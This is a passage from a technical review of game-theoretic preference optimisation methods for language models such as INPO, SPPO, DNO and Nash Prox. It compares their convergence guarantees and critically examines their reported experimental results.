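Larger steps do much better in the cycle. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with a step size of 4, twelve optimistic updates lead to (0.385, 0.264, 0.351). The divergence falls from 0.070 to 0.013 and the exploitability from 0.050 to 0.015, without a penalty or stored models. But at a step size of 6, which the earlier runs used, the method is exactly at the edge of stability, and a policy close to the equilibrium circles it without getting nearer or farther.

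Uniqueness is also a strong assumption, since two interchangeable best answers are enough to break it. A 2026 ICLR paper by Chen and co-authors instead assumes that a full-support equilibrium exists, and proves a linear convergence rate after an initial phase. For language models, however, this assumption fails even more often than uniqueness does, in practically every case.

### Methods that solve the regularised game

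Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), by Zhou and colleagues, also anticipates the opponent, but within the regularised game. It takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then goes back and takes the real step with those win rates. In the three-response cycle, a small step of this kind changes the distance from the regularised equilibrium by a factor of about

1 − ητ − η²/216

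The last term is the outward drift of ordinary mirror descent with its sign reversed, so it now moves the policy inward. With τ = 0.01 and a step size of 6, where magnetic mirror descent spiralled outward, an extragradient update brings the policy about a fifth closer to equilibrium. Each update needs a second batch of samples and a second round of fitting. Zhou and colleagues prove that the final policy converges at a linear rate in the regularised game, and at a polynomial rate in the original game when the penalty is small enough.

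Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), an earlier algorithm from the group behind ONPO, is mirror descent on the regularised game with a fixed reference. Its original analysis assumes that the ratio of any policy's probabilities to the reference's is bounded. The COMAL paper proves, without this assumption, that each update multiplies the policy's divergence from the regularised game's equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ/2, if η is at most τ/(τ² + 1/2). COMAL uses INPO to solve each of its regularised games, so the two algorithms differ only in whether the reference moves.

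The table compares the guarantees, all of which are for the tabular setting. A "fit" is one round of training the network on a batch of comparisons.

| Method | Game solved | Policy that converges | Rate | Main assumptions | Cost per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Regularised | Final | Linear | Step size at most about 2τ | One batch, one fit |
| EGPO | Regularised; original if τ is small | Final | Linear; polynomial for the original game | Small enough step size | Two batches, two fits |
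| MPO | Original | Final | Linear within each regularised game, none for the moves | Ever more exact solutions | One batch, one fit, with many updates per move |
| COMAL | Original | Final | Linear within each regularised game, none for the moves | Full-support equilibrium; error shrinking as 1/t⁴ | One batch, one fit, with many updates per move |
| ONPO | Original | Average and final | 1/T for the average, linear for the final | Unique equilibrium, for the final policy only | One batch, two fits |
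| Optimistic multiplicative weights (Chen and co-authors) | Original | Final | Linear after an initial phase | Full-support equilibrium | One batch, one fit |

No method in the table has a useful convergence rate for the final policy in the original game under assumptions that a language model would meet. EGPO comes closest, but it approaches the original game's equilibrium by shrinking the penalty, which a developer could also do with magnetic mirror descent, though more slowly.

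### Tests on small games

Wang and colleagues test convergence in Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game. They plot the duality gap and report that standard deep reinforcement learning methods have poor last-iterate convergence even in this game, but they give no numbers in the text.

The COMAL paper has a more informative test on a game with three responses. Response yb beats ya 90% of the time, yc beats yb 90% of the time, and ya beats yc 80% of the time. By the margin rule, the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). All methods start from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), where the exploitability is 0.14, and use a step size of 0.3.

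- Ordinary mirror descent and SPPO cycle and move away from the equilibrium. SPPO replaces the normalising total with a constant, but this makes little difference here.
- Repeated direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, jumps between policies that almost always give one response. Each new policy loses to another response, which the next round then adopts.
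- INPO, with τ = 0.1, converges to the wrong place. Solving the regularised game gives a limit of about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), with an exploitability of 0.029.
- COMAL, also with τ = 0.1, moves the reference 200 times with 25 updates in between. The duality gap falls to the order of 10⁻¹¹.

COMAL tolerates far more error in solving each game than its proof allows. Close to the equilibrium, 25 updates at these settings cover only about half the distance to each regularised solution, and the step size of 0.3 exceeds the 0.196 that the paper's theorem allows. Each round still cuts the distance to the original equilibrium by about an eighth, and 200 such rounds account for the final gap.

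The test favors COMAL in two ways. First, all three responses belong to one strong cycle, so the equilibrium has full support, and the game is one of the few that satisfy the theorem's assumption. Second, INPO's error depends on the chosen penalty. At τ = 0.01 the error would be several times smaller, though training would need smaller steps and many more of them. The comparison confirms that a fixed reference leaves a bias that a moving one removes, but it doesn't show how large the bias would be on ordinary prompts, where most answers are bad and a few good ones nearly tie.

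## From probability tables to neural networks

The updates described so far set the probability of each response separately. A language model can't be updated this way because its probabilities all depend on shared parameters θ. Training changes θ in small steps along a gradient, and each step shifts the probabilities of many responses to many prompts at once. To run one of these algorithms on a language model, a developer needs a loss that can be computed from a few sampled responses and whose gradient moves the model roughly to where the exact update would have put it. Each method makes a different compromise to get such a loss.

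### Nash-MD as a policy gradient

Each Nash-MD step solves a maximisation problem. The next policy is the π that maximises

P(π beats πₜ^μ) − τ · KL(π, μ) − (1/ηₜ − τ) · KL(π, πₜ)

where πₜ^μ is the geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. At π = πₜ the last term has zero gradient, so the first small move away from πₜ depends only on the other two. Their gradient is an average over samples, because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Munos and colleagues therefore draw y from the network π_θ and y' from the mixture, and move θ along

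(P(y beats y') − 1/2 − τ · log(π_θ(y)/μ(y))) · ∇log π_θ(y)

A response becomes more probable if its lead over the opponent exceeds its penalty. The 1/2 is a baseline, a constant that reduces noise in the gradient estimate. It doesn't change the estimate's average because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log π_θ(y) zero.

The mixture is hard to sample from because normalising it requires a sum over every possible response. As Wu and colleagues note, the practical algorithm instead mixes one token at a time, which gives a different policy. Suppose two models both open an answer with A or B at equal odds and agree on everything after A. After B there are two possible continuations. One model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. An even geometric mixture of whole responses opens with A 62.5% of the time, because every response that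 opens with B is improbable under one of the models. Mixing token by token opens with A half the time. The opponent in training is therefore not exactly the one in the theorem, and generating its answers requires running two networks for every token.

### SPPO's squared loss

SPPO avoids the mixture by treating the mirror descent update as a regression target. Taking logarithms of the exact update gives

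log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η · aₜ(y) − log Zₜ

where aₜ(y) is the response's lead over the current policy. Wu and colleagues sample K responses per prompt from πₜ, have the judge compare them with one another, and average the results to estimate each lead. This takes on the order of K² judge queries. They then train the network to minimise the average of

(log(π_θ(y)/πₜ(y)) − η · aₜ(y))²

The normalising total Zₜ has disappeared because they assume it equals one. (In their notation, which uses win rates in place of leads, they replace its logarithm with η/2.) Estimating it from B further samples would have taken about K·B queries. The assumption would be right if every comparison were a coin toss, since with many samples every response would then win half the time.

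Zₜ is generally above one, so the targets are too high and the target probabilities add up to more than one. The error is small when the step size η is small. For two equally probable responses with leads of 0.1 and −0.1, Zₜ is 1.005 at η = 1. But at SPPO's η of 1,000, Zₜ is about e¹⁰⁰/2, so no policy can come near the targets.

At the start of a round, π_θ equals πₜ, and the gradient of the loss is the average of −2η · aₜ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y), which is a policy gradient with the win rate as the reward. Replacing log Zₜ with any other constant would not change this average, because the constant acts as a baseline. Later in the round, the constant does matter, because π_θ has changed but the samples still come from πₜ. The average of ∇log π_θ(y) over those samples is no longer zero, so a wrong constant pushes the probabilities of all sampled responses up or down together.

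### From DPO to the practical version of DNO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the RLHF solution, which multiplies μ(y) by exp(r(y)/τ). Turned around, this says that a policy π is optimal for the scores r(y) = τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)) plus a constant. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant, so one can fit the policy to comparisons directly, without a reward model. For a pair in which y_w beat y_l, the loss is

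−log σ(τ · [log(π_θ(y_w)/μ(y_w)) − log(π_θ(y_l)/μ(y_l))])

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

DNO adapts this to the preference game. It uses the current policy πₜ as the reference and replaces the scores with win rates against πₜ. For two responses, the network implies a difference in win rates of

d = (1/η) · [log(π_θ(y₁)/πₜ(y₁)) − log(π_θ(y₂)/πₜ(y₂))]

and the true difference is d* = wₜ(y₁) − wₜ(y₂). The theoretical loss is the cross-entropy between σ(d*) and σ(d). It is smallest when d equals d* for every pair, which is exactly the mirror descent update, and the normalising total cancels in the subtraction.

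Measuring win rates for every response takes too many comparisons, so the version used for language models is simpler. Tsai and colleagues describe four steps in each round.

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy and add an answer from a stronger "teacher" model.
2. Have an annotator, usually a large language model, rate every response against a rubric.
3. Form pairs only where the ratings differ by a large margin, and mix in some pairs from earlier rounds.
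4. Train with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

This discards the size of the preference. Two win rates differ by at most one, so the target σ(d*) never exceeds 0.73. DPO in effect sets the target to one, so its loss for a pair keeps falling however far apart the two probabilities move. The justification is that multiplying the win rates by a large enough factor would bring the targets for large-margin pairs close to one, but that amounts to using a larger step size. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data therefore determine how far the policy moves.

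The ratings also discard cycles, because each response gets a single number. What remains is repeated DPO with carefully chosen pairs.

Wu and colleagues also object that DPO-style losses depend only on the gap between winner and loser, so the loss can fall while the winner becomes less probable, if the loser's probability falls faster. SPPO instead sets a separate target for each response. For a single pair with a clear winner, it pushes the winner's log-ratio towards η/2 and the loser's towards −η/2.

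### Online IPO is self-play on the regularised game

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, so that the gap has a finite target. The online version draws both responses from the current network at every step. Write ℓ(y) for log(π_θ(y)/μ(y)), and let p be 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 if it prefers y'. The loss for the pair is

(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y') − (p − 1/2)/τ)²

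and the gradient ignores the effect of θ on which responses come up. Calandriello and co-authors showed in 2024 that, on average, this gradient is the one that self-play on the regularised game would use. The derivation is short. Differentiating the loss gives

(2/τ) · A · (∇log π_θ(y) − ∇log π_θ(y')), with A = 1/2 − p + τ · (ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'))

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of A, because p becomes 1 − p. Both responses come from the same policy, so the two halves of the bracket contribute equally and the average is (4/τ) times the average of A · ∇log π_θ(y). Averaging A over the opponent's response y' leaves

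1/2 − w(y) + τ · ℓ(y) − τ · KL(π_θ, μ)

where w(y) is the win rate of y against the current policy. The first and last terms don't depend on y, so they are baselines and drop out. The average gradient of the loss is then

−(4/τ) · average of (w(y) − τ · ℓ(y)) · ∇log π_θ(y)

This is −4/τ times the gradient of P(π_θ beats π') − τ · KL(π_θ, μ), where π' is a frozen copy of the current policy. Lowering the IPO loss therefore raises the model's payoff in the regularised game against itself. If the policy is a table of probabilities, the gradient is zero when w(y) − τ · ℓ(y) is the same for every response, which is the equation for the regularised equilibrium.

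Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the match holds for each sampled pair as well as on average, if each response serves as the baseline for the other. Online IPO needs one judge query per pair and does not sample from a mixture. Its gradient differs from Nash-MD's only in that the opponent is the current policy.

The equivalence also weakens an argument for SPPO. Wu and colleagues say SPPO outperforms IPO because SPPO is close to the policy gradient. But with fresh samples, IPO's gradient is also a policy gradient, so this explanation can only apply to IPO trained on pairs collected beforehand.

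### SPIN plays against human answers

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning, 2024) also has "self-play" in its name but does not solve a preference game. It takes a dataset of prompts with human-written answers. In each round it samples an answer from the previous version of the model, labels the human answer the winner and the model's answer the loser without a judge comparing them, and trains with a DPO-style loss.

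In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse SPIN as a game between the model and a scoring function used to distinguish human answers from the model's. The game ends when the model's answers have the same distribution as the data, because then no scoring function can distinguish them. If the dataset gives y1 to a prompt 30% of the time and y2 70% of the time, SPIN trains the model toward those proportions, even if every reader prefers y1. In that case, the equilibrium of the preference game would give y1 every time.

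SPIN's labels are wrong whenever the model's answer is at least as good as the human one, and this happens more often as the model improves. Li and colleagues warn that the score can then overfit these pairs and propose a penalty that keeps it bounded. Their framework also includes SPPO and INPO, with preferred and rejected samples in place of human and model answers. The similarity is in the form of the losses. A small duality gap in the imitation game means that the model resembles its data, but a rival might still beat it under a judge.

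### What the convergence proofs need when the policy is a network

A player's payoff in the regularised game is concave in the policy's probabilities, so a policy at which the gradient vanishes is a best reply. The payoff isn't concave in the parameters, even with one parameter per response and π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y). In the earlier example, a response beats all others 75% of the time but starts with a probability of 1%. Mirror descent raises its log-probability in proportion to its lead of about 0.25. A gradient step on the parameters multiplies that lead by the response's probability, so learning starts a hundred times more slowly.

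Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for self-play gradient steps, and therefore for online IPO, under weaker conditions than concavity. The main condition is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality: the squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the policy's exploitability in the regularised game, so the gradient is never small far from equilibrium. They also assume that a change in the parameters changes the policy's probabilities by at most G times as much. They verify the conditions for policies with one parameter per response. They also verify them, up to an error for what the network can't represent, for networks in which every direction of change in the parameters alters the output. A language model with billions of parameters probably has many directions that barely alter its output.

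The opponent causes the main difficulty. Let g be the gradient, γ the learning rate and E the exploitability. A small step improves the policy's payoff against the old opponent by about γ|g|². But the opponent is a copy of the policy, so it moves too, and the best reply moves with it. Tiapkin and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

(γG/2) · |g| · √(2E/τ)

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality gives E ≤ |g|²/(2m), so the loss is at most γ|g|² · G/(2√(τm)). If τ · m ≥ G² (βm ≥ G² in the paper's notation), the loss cancels no more than about half the gain, and with exact gradients exploitability falls by a fixed fraction per step. A smaller learning rate doesn't help satisfy this condition, because the gain and loss are both proportional to γ. But in the tabular analysis of mirror descent, the outward drift shrank with the square of the step size, so small enough steps worked for any penalty.

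Sampling noise is also harder to suppress here than in ordinary gradient descent, where the damage is proportional to γ² and a smaller learning rate γ reduces it. Here the random part of each step also moves the opponent, and the bound on that damage is proportional to γ. With a constant batch size, the proof leaves an error that more steps don't remove, so Tiapkin and colleagues let the batch grow in proportion to the number of steps. In the simplest case, with a single prompt and one parameter per response, reaching an exploitability of ε takes roughly 1/ε steps and 1/ε² comparisons. For networks and many prompts, it takes 1/ε² steps and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, so halving the exploitability requires sixteen times as many comparisons. Their language-model runs used a fixed batch of 32 prompts.

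#### Whether the stability condition is necessary

With the constants from the proof, the condition is very restrictive. For three responses that the reference policy plays equally often, G is 1 and m is τ · exp(−2/τ)/144, so τ must be at least 13. With a penalty that strong, training can change the odds between two responses by at most 8%. Tiapkin and colleagues tried values of τ between 0.001 and 0.1 in their language-model runs.

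Their theoretical section leaves open whether the condition reflects a real instability or only the method of proof. A calculation near the equilibrium favours the second explanation, at least for a table with one parameter per response. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the penalty again outweighs the outward drift for any τ above zero. In the three-response cycle with τ = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, every learning rate below about 6.4 moves a nearby policy closer to the equilibrium, although τ is 1,300 times smaller than the theorem requires. The calculation doesn't cover policies far from the equilibrium or noisy gradients.

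Later in the paper they say the baselines' uneven progress in their experiments directly demonstrates that the condition is necessary. That claim is too strong, because exploitability can rise for a while in a run that eventually converges. In their rock-paper-scissors test it did so for every method, including the one they designed to be stable.

### A second anchor

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the condition on τ with a proximal point method, which adds a second KL penalty of strength s towards a saved copy of the policy, πₖ. The algorithm trains by self-play until it has nearly solved this game, saves the result as πₖ₊₁, and repeats. The two penalties act like a single penalty of strength τ + s towards a geometric mixture of μ and πₖ, so the theorem covers each round if s is large enough.

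Raising τ would also do this, but it would change the equilibrium. The second penalty leaves the equilibrium unchanged because it is zero once training settles and the policy matches its saved copy. Unlike COMAL, the method also keeps μ fixed, so its target is still the regularised equilibrium.

The KL divergence from that equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τ/(2s) per round, down to a floor that depends on how accurately each game is solved. A stronger anchor (larger s) makes each round more stable but slows convergence. With s = 10τ, halving the divergence takes about 14 rounds. In the three-response example at τ = 0.01, satisfying the proof's condition would require an s of about 13, and halving the divergence would then take about 1,800 rounds. The theorem is an advance because it holds for weak penalties, but its logarithmic bound on the number of rounds leaves out constants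 of this size.

Nash Prox, the version for neural networks, never solves a game fully. It uses the IPO loss with two changes. The target becomes (p − 1/2)/(τ + s), and ℓ(y) becomes a weighted average of the log-ratios to the reference and to the saved copy:

ℓ(y) = [τ · log(π_θ(y)/μ(y)) + s · log(π_θ(y)/π_target(y))] / (τ + s)

After every gradient step, the saved copy's parameters move a fraction κ of the way towards the trained network's, which makes the copy an exponential moving average of past networks. About 1/κ steps correspond to one round. The theorem covers only complete rounds, but in the synthetic tests described below, updating the copy gradually worked better than replacing it at intervals. Letting κ shrink during training matched the best fixed value and was less sensitive to tuning.

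### Synthetic games

Tiapkin and colleagues compared the methods on randomly generated games with 100 possible responses. Each prompt was a random 2 × 2 matrix that determined all the preference probabilities, in a form that Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce. The policy was a small network with 128 hidden units, the reference policy was uniform, and τ was 0.01. They tuned the learning rate for each method and averaged the results over 25 runs.

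Nash Prox, with s = 10τ, reached the lowest exploitability in the regularised game. None of the baselines (online IPO, online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO) improved steadily. EGPO's trial step did not stabilise training, although it makes the policy spiral inward when the policy is a table of probabilities.

Online DPO diverged, but this is weak evidence about stability because the method isn't designed to find the Nash equilibrium. It moves toward the RLHF solution when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The preferences here don't follow that model, so online DPO fits scores that can't represent them.

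In rock-paper-scissors, where each response always beats the next, EGPO's correction did help, especially early on, but Nash Prox did better later. The difference between the two tests suggests that the two-step correction fails because of approximation by a network, and not only because the game is cyclic. Both tests deliberately use strongly cyclic preferences, so they show how the methods perform in the hardest case.

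### Cost on language models

Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the paper's language-model experiments because they estimated that the existing implementations would need about 1,000 GPU-hours for each combination of settings. The bottleneck for Nash-MD was sampling from the geometric mixture. For EGPO, it was repeatedly moving the optimiser's state off the GPU and back to make the trial step and then undo it.

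A full run of Nash Prox, online IPO or online DPO on a 4-billion-parameter model took about 11 hours on two GPUs, plus a third for the judge, or about 33 GPU-hours. The roughly thirtyfold gap comes more from current software than from the algorithms. EGPO's two updates should only about double the compute, and Nash-MD's mixture requires a second network during generation. Still, the language-model comparison in which Nash Prox did best included neither of the methods with the strongest theory for the regularised game.

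Another problem with EGPO at this scale is that the policy-gradient form of its theory requires samples drawn uniformly from all possible responses, as Tiapkin and colleagues point out. For a language model, nearly all of those responses are random strings of tokens.

Nash Prox's stability requires extra memory, because the method computes a third set of log-probabilities. The increase is small when only a small adapter (a set of added matrices) is trainable and the rest of the network is shared, as in these runs.

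### Solving the game at inference time

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, September 2026) describes a method that does not change the network's parameters. It draws N responses to a prompt from an existing model, has a judge compare every pair, computes the equilibrium of the resulting N × N game, and samples its answer from that equilibrium. The method works even when a developer can reach the model only through a company's interface. It extends best-of-N sampling, which returns the response with the highest reward-model score.

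Two methods solve the small game. Best-of-Nash uses linear programming, while Nash Mirror Descent runs optimistic mirror descent on the N probabilities and returns the average policy. Averaging is difficult for trained networks but easy here because each policy is a list of N numbers. The guarantees for the tabular setting therefore hold exactly for the sampled game.

Guarantees against rivals in the sample don't automatically extend to rivals outside it. Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap in the full game by 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent. Here ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base model, and C is one divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. Both bounds require the sample size N to be at least 4C · log(2/ε). With ten equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, Best-of-Nash needs 212 samples to guarantee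 a gap of at most 0.3. For a language model, C is astronomically large, so the bounds are too loose to be useful. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of εC in the worst case, so a useful guarantee would have to exclude rivals that play responses the base model almost never writes.

In practice, most of the computation is in the judging. Best-of-N needs N scores, while the game needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 120 for 16 samples and 2,016 for 64. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel the judge's position bias, doubles this. Nash Mirror Descent is faster than linear programming but makes the same number of judge queries. Its speed advantage hardly matters, because for 64 samples the linear program takes only millions of arithmetic operations, far fewer than a single pass through a large judge.

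Both algorithms did substantially better than the base model on three preference datasets, and on one of these, a summarisation dataset, they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. Because this method needs new comparisons for every prompt, while training needs them only once, it suits small volumes of prompts or models that the developer can't retrain.

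## How stable the methods are when training language models

Only experiments can show whether these methods stay stable when training uses a few sampled answers, an imperfect judge and a small number of gradient steps. The main experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all of them stop after three rounds.

### The summarisation test of 2023

In the earliest test, on text summarisation, Munos and colleagues varied the starting model's weight in the mixture that Nash-MD plays against. With a weight of 0.125, the trained model won 59.8% of its comparisons with an RLHF baseline. It won 48.9% with a weight of zero, which is pure self-play, and 14.8% with a weight of one, where the opponent is always the starting model.

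Saturation is a more likely explanation for the last figure than cyclic preferences. Once a model beats its opponent almost every time, the judge's win probabilities for good and very good summaries are nearly the same, which leaves little to learn from. Cyclic preferences are an unlikely cause because the best reply to the starting model is an RLHF solution with win rates as scores, so it should roughly match RLHF unless preferences are strongly cyclic. Munos and colleagues warned about differences in the learned models, so they did not offer these numbers as a ranking of the methods.

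### SPPO and its rivals, round by round

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares SPPO with repeated DPO and repeated IPO, and proposes a modified SPPO, also called S-SPPO. The SPPO scores are the published ones, from three rounds with PairRM as the judge. For repeated DPO and IPO, Chen, Zhu and colleagues kept SPPO's sampling, judge and checkpoint selection and changed only the loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

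| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, repeated DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | 17.1% | 24.3% | 28.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO | 22.9% | 31.3% | 37.1% | 41.0% |

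Repeated DPO and IPO get worse after an early peak, while SPPO keeps improving. The judge and the prompts were the same, so the loss function probably explains the difference. IPO's answers grew from about 1,700 to 2,760 characters between the first and third rounds, and its uncorrected win rate rose from 20.8% to 22.5% while its length-controlled rate fell. Implementation matters almost as much as the choice of loss. A model from the company Snorkel, also trained with three rounds of DPO on the same Mistral model with PairRM as judge, scored 26.4%, four points above the DPO run in the table.

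SPPO looks less steady on two other benchmarks, MT-Bench (80 two-turn questions, which GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10) and Arena-Hard (500 difficult open-ended prompts). Over the three rounds, the Llama model's average MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.97 to 7.93, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 30.1 to 29.8. Chen and colleagues call the Arena-Hard decline a "severe performance collapse".

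The evidence that SPPO degrades within three rounds is weak, although three rounds may be too few for any decline to show. A win rate near 30% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than the 1.2-point drop, and repeating the training adds more variation. When another group trained the same Llama model three times with INPO, the Arena-Hard scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points at the best setting. Over the same three rounds of SPPO, the AlpacaEval score rose by 7 points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 78.2% after the third round, compared with 76.4% for the base model.

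The choice of judge also affects scores more than most differences between methods do. When Chen and colleagues evaluated the released SPPO models with a newer GPT-4 Turbo judge, the final Llama model scored 44.8%, compared with 38.8% under the older judge. The base model's score rose by a similar amount, so training improved the score by about 16 points under both judges. Comparing models within one evaluation is therefore much more reliable than comparing absolute scores between papers.

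### Larger steps and a longer run

The best evidence on stability comes from *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), in which Nan, Li and colleagues trained every configuration three times. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used 20,000 new prompts in each of three rounds, taken from UltraFeedback, a public collection that most of these experiments share. They compared INPO, which runs mirror descent on the regularised game, with their own method, DENPO, at four step sizes. The table gives the length-controlled win rate after the third round, judged by GPT-4o-mini, and its standard deviation over the three runs. The base model scored 34.8%.

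| Step size η | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 53.7 ± 0.4% | 52.0 ± 1.3% |
| 267 | 52.1 ± 2.6% | 52.6 ± 3.1% |
| 533 | 46.3 ± 2.9% | 57.6 ± 2.9% |
| 1,067 | 30.2 ± 2.4% | 58.3 ± 1.0% |

At the largest step size, INPO ended below the base model on all four benchmark scores in all three runs. Its Arena-Hard score fell from the base model's 36.4% to 17.7%, a drop much too large to be explained by noise.

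The loss is the more likely cause of this failure. Cycles can't explain it, because the judge during training was a reward model. The step size sets the gap in log-probability that the loss aims for between a better and a worse answer. That gap was already unreachable, and an eightfold increase in step size makes it even more extreme. At the largest step size, Nan and colleagues also cut the KL penalty to a quarter of its original value, which may have contributed by weakening the protection against over-optimising the judge.

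DENPO adds a loss term and a second policy, the explorer, to INPO. The loss term raises the probability of answers that the current model has just produced, which keeps each update close to the current model. Nan and colleagues train the explorer towards answers whose probability rose most in the latest update, then use its answers as training examples.

There is a theoretical reason to use the explorer. A model that learns only from its own samples may never see a good answer that the starting model almost never writes. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO's duality gap stays above a constant until the number of samples grows exponentially in 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The exponent is 1/(4τ), so at τ = 0.0025, the largest penalty in their experiments, INPO would need around e¹⁰⁰ samples. They prove that ENPO, the theoretical version of their method, avoids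 this exponential growth. But the proof uses a step size of about 2τ, and the step sizes in the experiments were between 27,000 and 850,000 times larger.

The results suggest that DENPO's advantage comes more from the first addition, the extra term, than from the explorer. At the smallest step size, INPO did as well as DENPO or slightly better, and DENPO did better only at larger step sizes. This is what one would expect if the extra term mainly protects training from steps that are too large, but the comparison changes both parts at once, so it can't separate their effects. INPO got its best results at the smallest step size tested and DENPO at the largest, so either method might have done better outside that range.

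Nan and colleagues extended one INPO run to six rounds to match the compute used by three DENPO rounds. The best of the six models scored 54.0%, but the last scored 45.6%. This 8.4-point drop is more than three times INPO's largest standard deviation in the two best settings, though the last model was still far better than the base model. It is only one run, but it suggests that three rounds are too few to judge stability, and that developers should keep the model that scores best on validation data rather than the newest one.

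XPO, a reward-based method that also explores unfamiliar answers, scored 47.1% after three rounds. Comparing it with INPO suggests that the game has some advantage, but Nan and colleagues list no step-size sweep for XPO.

### A re-implementation of DNO

Tsai and colleagues ran their re-implementation of DNO in the second half of 2024, using 63,967 UltraFeedback prompts split equally across three rounds. They sampled five answers per prompt, used GPT-4o as both teacher and rater, and trained only a small adapter. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and 45.3% over the three rounds. Mistral 7B rose from 6.8% to 9.9%, 13.6% and 18.4%.

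The Llama result is higher than the 41.4% of Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters, but small models can also outscore larger ones on this benchmark without game-based training. Tsai and colleagues point to SimPO, which trains once on a fixed set of comparisons. It took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7% on the public leaderboard, above the 34.4% of the 70-billion-parameter version. Among game-based methods, INPO reached 42.6% from a different Llama-3-8B starting model, and SPPO reached 38.8%. The SimPO, INPO and SPPO scores use the standard judge and opponent, so they can't be compared with the DNO scores, but they give no evidence that training with a game works better than a simple loss on good data.

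Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO and online DPO, and both ended below the base model, at 31.3% and 29.9%. They draw no conclusion about either method because they tried only two learning rates for each. That caution is right, since the choice between those two rates could shift win rates by 5 to 10 points in their experiments, as much as the gap between many published methods. SPPO's large gains in its inventors' experiments and its failure here mostly show how much tuning matters.

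#### What the teacher contributes

A separate set of runs tested DNO with parts removed. The full method scored 43.9%. Without GPT-4o's answers it scored 37.0%, almost the same as offline DPO trained once on the original UltraFeedback ratings. Always treating GPT-4o's answer as the winner, as SPIN does, gave 35.2%. GPT-4o's answers therefore help, provided the model's own answers can be ranked above them. Self-play alone accounts for less of the gain, though it still scored 5.3 points above the base model.

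DNO carries over comparison pairs from earlier rounds. A run without these pairs scored 35.0%, almost 10 points below the matching run that had them. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model that no longer sees old comparisons returns to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalised. This resembles the circling of mirror descent, and mixing in old data is a little like averaging over past opponents. Cyclic preferences are unlikely to be the cause, though, because DNO's ratings can't represent them. Ordinary forgetting as the network trains on new data is enough to explain the result.

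All these comparisons are limited because they rely on single runs. In another set of runs with a different training script, the version with the standard rating margin scored 37.7%, while the full method scored 43.9% at the same margin. This 6-point difference between two implementations of nearly the same recipe is as large as some of the effects the experiment was meant to measure.

### Nash Prox against two baselines

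Tiapkin and colleagues started with a supervised fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B and trained it for one pass over about 80,000 prompts, or roughly 2,500 updates. Gemma-2-2B judged pairs of answers during training, and the much larger Gemma-3-27B judged the final comparisons. The model sampled fresh answers at every step, so training was not divided into rounds.

Nash Prox won 94.3% of its comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, 56.3% with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO. Online IPO and online DPO also each beat the starting model about 93% of the time, so most of the improvement comes from training against a judge, and the choice of method adds a few points.

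The lead of a few points over online IPO and online DPO is also uncertain. The final judge saw each pair of answers in both orders to cancel position bias, and Tiapkin and colleagues discarded the roughly 40% of comparisons in which its choice changed. If those counted as ties, the win rates against online IPO and online DPO would shrink to about 54% and 52%. The confidence intervals of ±1.7 points also look too narrow. By the paper's formula, intervals that narrow would require about 13,000 consistent judgments, but the validation set has about 4,220 prompts. Unless the test used several answers per prompt, the interval would be closer to ±4 points, and the lead over online DPO would not be significant at the paper's 99.9% confidence level.

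Tuning also favoured Nash Prox. Tiapkin and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate against the starting model, using the same judge that decided the final comparisons. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for the two baselines, and 27 combinations for Nash Prox, which has an additional setting with three options.

The chosen settings suggest another explanation for the result. Online IPO did best with a KL penalty of 0.01 towards the starting model. Nash Prox did best with a penalty of 0.001 towards the starting model and 0.01 towards a running average of its own recent versions. Nash Prox's combined penalty is about as strong as Online IPO's, but it lets the model move much farther from the starting point over time. Its advantage may therefore come as much from solving a game with a weaker permanent penalty as from more stable training. Nash Prox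 would still be useful in that case, since the second penalty may be what makes the weak one safe, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

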